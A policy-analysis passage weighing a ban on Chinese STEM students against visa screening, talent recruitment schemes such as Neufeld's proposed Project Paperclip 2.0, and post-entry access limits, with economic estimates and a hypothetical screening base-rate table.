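Neufeld has since helped to estimate the effects of losing foreign STEM graduates. In *Brain Freeze*, Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026) estimate that if a third fewer foreign STEM graduates of American universities entered the workforce each year, the high-skill STEM workforce would end up 6.2% smaller, and 11.4% smaller at PhD level. The economy would lose $240 billion to $481 billion a year. These figures cover students of every nationality, so they are not an estimate of what excluding Chinese students would cost.

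The one-third fall is a scenario for the combined effect of ending OPT, limiting student stays to four years and favouring senior workers for H-1B visas. In a survey of 611 prospective students, the reported likelihood of enrolling fell from 67% to 57% if students lost the right to stay for the length of their course, and to 48% if OPT ended. Of 1,039 foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers already in the country, 54% said they would not have enrolled without OPT.

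People often do not do what they tell surveys they would, and the second group was not a random sample. Judge Saylor has since struck down the four-year limit, and The Korea Times reported a 15% fall in new enrolment for autumn 2026, less than half the fall in the scenario. However, Clemens and colleagues argue that ending OPT could produce the one-third fall even if just as many students came. They assume that half the graduates who now move from OPT to a work visa would still find a sponsor without OPT. About 48 in every 100 STEM graduates now reach a work visa, and under that assumption 31 would.

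The workforce estimate starts from the 7.84 million high-skill STEM workers in the United States in 2023, of whom 1.46 million (18.7%) were foreign-born people with American degrees. Losing a third of this group would shrink the workforce by 6.2%. Among PhDs the group's share is 34.6%, so the loss would be about 11.5% (11.4% in the paper's summary). The estimate assumes that graduates stay in the United States at the same rates as before and that the cut lasts for about two decades.

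Clemens and colleagues estimate the effect of losing these workers on GDP using a 2015 study of American cities by Giovanni Peri and others. The study implies that when foreign STEM workers' share of the labour force rises by one percentage point, annual productivity growth rises by 0.27 to 0.54 points. A third of 1.46 million is about 490,000 people, or 0.3% of the American labour force, so losing them would lower growth by 0.08 to 0.16 points a year. After ten years the economy would be roughly 0.8% to 1.6% smaller than it would otherwise have been. For a $30 trillion economy, that gives about the published range.

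This last step is much shakier than the workforce estimate. The figures seem to hold only if the whole shortfall of 490,000 workers exists from the first year, but it would take about two decades to build up. The loss ten years after a policy change would probably be smaller. Some of a city's growth may also come from companies and workers moving there from other American cities, which doesn't add to national growth.

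Other workers might also replace the missing graduates. Clemens and colleagues doubt this. The government extended OPT for STEM graduates in 2008, and the number of them on OPT had risen sixfold by 2019, with little sign that they displaced H-1B workers arriving from abroad. They infer that fewer graduates would not bring in more such workers, though they admit that this evidence is indirect. Companies already want far more H-1B workers than the cap allows, so other workers would probably take at least some of the graduates' places.

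Americans seem less likely to fill the gap. Most studies find that foreign students do not push Americans out of STEM courses nationally, though some find that they do at elite universities with a fixed number of places. Foreign students' fees can pay for more places for Americans.

Multiplying the GDP loss by the Chinese share of foreign students would not reliably estimate the loss from a ban on Chinese students. Chinese nationals with American doctorates stay in the United States at higher rates than the average for foreign graduates, so the loss per doctoral student would be larger. But universities could give some of the Chinese students' places to Indians and other foreigners, which would reduce the total loss.

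### Average gains and rare disasters

None of these estimates includes the cost of a major loss to national security. *Brain Freeze* subtracts nothing for espionage. Crane and colleagues discuss national security but could not put a dollar value on the harm or the benefit from foreign talent. The list of cases they used also leaves out attempts to smuggle weapons or controlled technology abroad, so their data omit some of the most serious conduct.

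If each of the 300,000 Chinese-born STEM workers is worth roughly $500,000 to the United States over six years, together they are worth about $150 billion. American weapons systems can cost tens or hundreds of billions to develop and build, so one disastrous leak could in principle cancel out the gains from all of these workers. We can't estimate how likely such a leak is from twenty years of ordinary thefts.

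The argument that an owner can still use a stolen technology is also weaker for weapons. A company whose design is stolen may keep its customers, but an army's rival may use a stolen design to build a defence against the weapon, and the army then has to spend heavily to regain its lead. Neufeld cares about America's lead over China, so he can't assume that military losses are as small as commercial ones.

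Losing researchers also harms security, and nobody has estimated that harm either. Neufeld reports that 37% of the people with advanced STEM degrees working on projects funded by the Defense Department are foreign-born. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) puts the foreign-born share of PhD-level computer and mathematical scientists at about 58%. A ban that kept out one future spy could also keep out many people who would have worked on American defence.

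Averages across all foreign talent are a weak basis for judging the risk from China because they hide how much of the total risk involves China. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, quotes the Justice Department in *Espionage 101* as saying that China was involved in over 90% of its state-linked economic espionage cases from 2011 to 2018. That is a share of prosecutions and doesn't show that a large share of Chinese students are spies.

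Risk also varies enormously among Chinese nationals. An engineer at a chip company may have far more to steal than an undergraduate in a mathematics lecture. The average gain is a strong argument against excluding all Chinese nationals, but an official can't use it to decide whether to let a particular researcher into a particular laboratory.

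## Screening and recruitment in place of a ban

Neufeld has written far more about how the government should find and recruit exceptional scientists than about how it should screen ordinary foreign students. In the 2024 essay he calls for better vetting procedures but doesn't describe them. He comes closest to doing so in *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists* (Neufeld, 2025), where he proposes a programme to admit 80 scientists a year, plus their families.

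### Project Paperclip 2.0

The original Project Paperclip brought German rocket engineers and other scientists to the United States after the Second World War. Neufeld wants a new Office of Talent Assessment, in either the Defense Department or the State Department, to similarly recruit foreign scientists in AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and other fields that matter to defence. Scientists at defence and national laboratories would tell the government who the leading foreigners in their fields are. Federally funded research centres would work out how to predict which of these foreigners would contribute most after moving.

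The office would judge candidates on their research and on "observable characteristics that predict when researchers pose security risks". It would vet them with the intelligence agencies, approach the ones it wanted and help them find jobs, housing and schools. Congress would set aside 80 green cards a year for the recruits and more for their families. In the meantime, Neufeld suggests, the Defense Department could make fuller use of the 100 H-1B visas reserved for certain defence research projects. It has been using only about 30% of them.

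There is some evidence that officials could spot scientific promise early. In *The Talent Scout State* (Institute for Progress, 2024), Neufeld and Hamidah Oderinwale cite research on contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each extra point a contestant scored was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers later and 4.5% more citations. Neufeld cites no comparable research on predicting which scientists will become spies. Such research would be much harder to do because there are so few known cases.

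Neufeld thinks active recruitment eases the problem, since the government can choose people who pose little risk. A recruiter with a long list and 80 places can drop anyone doubtful, whereas a consular officer who did that with student visas would turn away many harmless people. But he also believes that a few superstars can decide which country leads a field, and if so, a recruiter who drops every doubtful candidate may lose one of them.

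Neufeld wants the office to have some counterintelligence support but warns against deterring recruits with "a culture of suspicion". Departures among scientists of Chinese descent rose after the China Initiative began, which suggests that he is right to worry.

Neufeld does not say whether a Chinese national could be one of the 80. He writes that denying a rival a few top minds can make it less competitive, and the most obvious people to deny China are Chinese. But his example is again Arikan, and he stresses that China has begun recruiting foreigners who have no Chinese origins. He also doesn't say whether the office should count Chinese nationality as a sign of risk. Even if it didn't, 80 places for the whole world would make almost no difference to most Chinese graduate students.

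### Green cards for allies and for high earners

In his 2026 testimony, Neufeld also recommended conditional green cards for people from allied countries who work in critical technologies. The eligible countries would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), Japan, India and selected NATO members. After rigorous vetting, including screening by the intelligence agencies, recipients could work on projects funded by the Defense Department and other security agencies. The idea comes from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, though the 2024 essay describes the committee's version as a temporary visa.

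Chinese nationals could not use this scheme, but a Chinese-born researcher who had become a Canadian citizen apparently could, if she passed the vetting. Neufeld therefore seems willing to use citizenship as a first filter for defence work, which is much narrower than using it to bar people from the country.

His other proposal in the testimony doesn't single out any nationality. Congress would create a limited pool of green cards for the best-paid qualifying applicants, because Neufeld considers pay objective and hard to fake. A Chinese engineer at an American AI company might do very well under this rule, but a Chinese postdoctoral researcher probably wouldn't. Neufeld doesn't describe any special security vetting for the pool, though the ordinary checks on green card applicants would presumably still apply. Pay is a poor guide to risk, and the best-paid engineers at chip and AI companies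 may also have the most valuable secrets to take.

Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, suggested a larger change that would help Chinese scientists more. Congress could exempt from the green card caps everyone with a STEM doctorate and anyone with a job offer above a threshold such as $200,000. Chinese applicants wait so long partly because each country has its own cap in addition to the overall one. The Congressional Research Service estimated that a Chinese applicant in the advanced-degree category faced a wait of 18 years in 2020 and would face one of 51 years by 2030. For most other countries, the expected wait was a year or less.

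Neufeld calls the country limits unfair but opposes simply abolishing them. Without more green cards overall, he notes, doing so would raise the expected wait in 2030 for most other nationalities from one year to 37. The doctoral exemption avoids this trade-off because it adds green cards instead of moving them between countries. It would also reach far more Chinese researchers than Paperclip 2.0, although the plan contains much less about how to vet them.

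### The precedent of 1945

In the 2024 essay, Neufeld argues from history that the United States gained most when it gave foreign scientists real freedom. American intelligence officers drew up lists of German experts, and a programme brought them over "after careful vetting". The State Department objected above all to letting them immigrate and become citizens, but the military's Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency prevailed after some concessions. The Germans received security clearances, chose much of their own research and could move into private industry. Three of them later directed American space centres. Neufeld calls it only a slight exaggeration to say that America reached the moon "over the security objections of the immigration bureaucracy".

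The Soviet Union took more scientists, partly by force. In one operation, Soviet troops rounded up about 3,000 German specialists with their families, according to War on the Rocks. Neufeld writes that Soviet officials dictated their projects, restricted their movements and treated them mainly as sources of information. By the early 1950s the Soviet government had taken them off advanced work. It kept them secluded for at least a year, until what they knew was out of date, and then let them go.

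The contrast is a good argument for integrating recruits once they arrive, but it doesn't show that the Soviet Union lost the space race because of isolation. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961, after it had sent its Germans home.

Paperclip is an even weaker precedent for careful vetting. Schumm writes for History.com that President Truman had forbidden the agency to recruit Nazi Party members or active supporters. Officials evaded the ban by forging dossiers and suppressing evidence, according to The Scientist's *In The Name Of Scientific Gain, We Whitewashed Nazi Scientists*. Neufeld calls the programme controversial but never mentions the recruits' Nazi pasts.

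The National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)* describe some of the people this let in. Walter Schreiber had been instrumental in medical experiments on concentration camp inmates, and he fled to Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column exposed him. Arthur Rudolph, an engineer on the V-2 rocket, left the United States in 1984 after the Justice Department discovered his part in persecuting prisoners at the factory that built it. The scandal was over what the men had done in Germany, not any spying in America, but their cases show how recruiters who badly want someone may treat screening as an obstacle. That is a good reason to keep vetting independent of recruitment, which Neufeld's plan for a single office does not guarantee.

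The biggest difference from the present is that Nazi Germany no longer existed, so it could not threaten its former engineers' relatives or pay the engineers to report back, whereas China can do both. The other American programme Neufeld cites, a 1992 law that offered visas to Soviet scientists, also followed the collapse of the state they had worked for. His closest parallel is the Biden administration's 2022 plan to recruit Russian scientists during the war in Ukraine, but Congress never passed it.

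The essay leaves out Qian Xuesen, whose case is probably the closest to its subject. Qian was a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist ties, then kept him from leaving the country for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. The United States had treated him much as the Soviet Union treated its Germans, except that it released him to a rival that could make full use of him. His story supports Neufeld's warning about suspicion better than anything in the history of Paperclip.

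### The case for a total ban

George Fishman, a lawyer at the Center for Immigration Studies, made the opposite case in 2022. He accepted that not every Chinese student would do harm, but argued that enough would, and that the government had no workable way of telling which. He concluded that it might be time to consider barring all students and exchange visitors from China, or at least those in STEM and other fields useful to the Chinese army. He repeated the call in August 2025, in a piece for the center responding to Trump's talk of admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

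Fishman's argument is partly about capacity. Chinese students received 107,974 F visas in 2019, and a visa interview may last only a few minutes. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, objects that officials don't hand out student visas haphazardly, since applicants must submit documents and attend an interview. That is true, but it hardly answers Fishman, because an officer can act on a worrying connection only if the applicant admits it or an intelligence agency has already put it in a database.

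The law also limits what officers can do with the information they have. Fishman relies on a staff report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report found that officers could refuse a visa to someone likely to break export controls, but those controls often don't cover new technologies. Taking part in a Chinese talent programme was not a ground for refusal, and the State Department did not systematically track participants. The government refused less than 5% of the Chinese applications that officers sent for a special review of technology risks.

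Fishman's strongest point is that screening before entry, however thorough, can't find a relationship that doesn't yet exist. A student may have no link to Chinese intelligence when she applies and come under pressure later. Fishman quotes a State Department official who told the Senate in 2018 that foreign students, often with no bad intent, are "later co-opted to work for their government". An FBI official testified that intelligence services often leave students alone until they go home, during a break or after their degree.

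This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on visa screening alone. But a ban on new students would not affect Chinese-born people who are already permanent residents or citizens, and they make up most of the known insiders. Fishman also concedes that removing the students already in the country would be extremely difficult. If much of the pressure comes when graduates go home, that is partly a reason to let more of them stay, as Neufeld wants, though people who stay still visit their families.

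### An example with 10,000 applicants

How much a ban would add to screening depends on how many people are dangerous and how often the screening is wrong. The numbers that follow are hypothetical and are not Neufeld's.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for visas and 10 of them would pass secrets to China. That is one in a thousand, the rate the Institute for Defense Analyses assumed for theft. Suppose also that screening catches 90% of the people who would pass secrets and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless applicants. It will catch nine of the ten, but it will also flag about 500 of the other 9,990, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags would pass secrets.

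The government could respond in several ways. The follow-up investigation in the table would confirm as risky 90% of the risky people it looked at and clear 95% of the harmless ones.

| Policy | Risky people admitted | Harmless people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone who is flagged | 1 | about 500 |
| Investigate those flagged, then decide | about 2 | about 25 |
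| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,990 |

A total ban stops one more risky person than refusing everyone who is flagged, but it also turns away about 9,490 more harmless people. That could be worth it only if the one person would do enormous damage, such as by leaking weapons secrets, and a person on a student visa would rarely get near them.

Real screening would probably have higher error rates than these. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through a similar case, with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees and a lie detector more accurate than real ones. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies also flagged 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold for a failed result cut the false alarms to 39 but let eight spies through. The council advised agencies that use the test at all to treat a failed result only as a reason to investigate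 further.

The example also suggests another explanation for Fishman's figures. He takes the refusal rate of under 5% in special reviews as a sign of weak screening. But if nearly everyone flagged is harmless, a careful review should clear nearly everyone, so we can't tell from the low rate whether the reviews were careful or lax.

Better information would help most by reducing the number of harmless applicants who are flagged. If it cut the rate of wrongful flags from 5% to 1%, about 100 people would be flagged instead of 500. The commission's staff suggested that officers might look for facts such as membership of a talent programme, a government scholarship that requires the student to return, and undisclosed military service. These facts concern a person's obligations and are better evidence of risk than nationality or field of study. A follow-up check also has to use new evidence, because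 checking the same database twice would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

Screening would take a lot of staff. At a 5% error rate, screening the Chinese students who received F visas in 2019 would have produced about 5,400 false alarms. Intelligence agencies could easily investigate Neufeld's 80 recruits one by one, but he has not explained how they would handle thousands of students.

Burnham's position is close to the third row of the table. In his brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, *Escalating Science and Tech Rivalry, State Department Announces Plans to Revoke Chinese Student Visas* (2025), he wants the government to focus on people credibly engaged in theft or connected to China's military industry, and to spare students who pose no clear danger. He still takes the danger of pressure seriously, noting that Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with intelligence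 officials.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another critic of Beijing, similarly thinks closer scrutiny of student visas could be good if officials are precise about it, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Fear Brain Drain as the Trump Administration Targets Foreign Students*.

Both positions are broadly compatible with Neufeld's approach, but reviving the China Initiative, as Burnham wants, could defeat his own purpose. A false alarm does little harm if it only causes a few weeks' delay, but if it leads to a prosecution, it can drive away the person's colleagues as well.

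### Limiting access after entry

Even a perfect visa check would miss people recruited after they arrive. If Chinese intelligence recruited another 10 of the 10,000 that way, the screening in the example would stop only nine or ten of the eventual 20. Fishman would respond with a ban, but the government could also limit what people can access once they are in the country.

Such limits reduce the harm from both kinds of screening error. If officials admitted the 500 wrongly flagged people but kept them off sensitive projects, the United States would still get most of their work. A spy whom the screening missed would also have less to steal, provided the limits covered everyone in the laboratory, not only those already under suspicion.

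Neufeld's essay points toward screening and recruitment rather than a ban. One lesson he draws from the old talent programmes is that foreign specialists can help national security while working in private industry, without access to sensitive information. He adds that access may sometimes be appropriate with careful vetting and monitoring. He is writing about foreign experts in general and doesn't say when a Chinese national should have access.

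The House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025) goes further. The committee accuses the Biden administration of failing to enforce the 2020 proclamation, and calls for tighter vetting and for restrictions on Chinese nationals while they live in the United States. Such rules would be targeted screening if they kept particular people out of particular laboratories, but a blanket restriction imposed after entry if they kept every Chinese national out of whole fields of research.

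Protecting the technology itself avoids that choice. In advice to the government on its AI plans, the Institute for Progress (2025) recommended tying federal help for AI data centres to strict security, including personnel screening and monitoring. It also wanted the Defense Department to build a pilot centre able to withstand routine attacks from the most capable state hackers, a standard it said no AI training centre had yet reached. In the same submission, the institute asked for a talent programme modelled on Project Paperclip, which suggests it sees recruitment and security as complementary. Neufeld isn't a named author, so these are the institute's positions and not necessarily his.

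These controls work against hackers and American-born insiders as well as foreign spies. They also cost money and slow people down, and the institute argues that companies racing one another won't adopt enough of them without government help. They suit a company guarding an unreleased AI model much better than a university laboratory that intends to publish its results.
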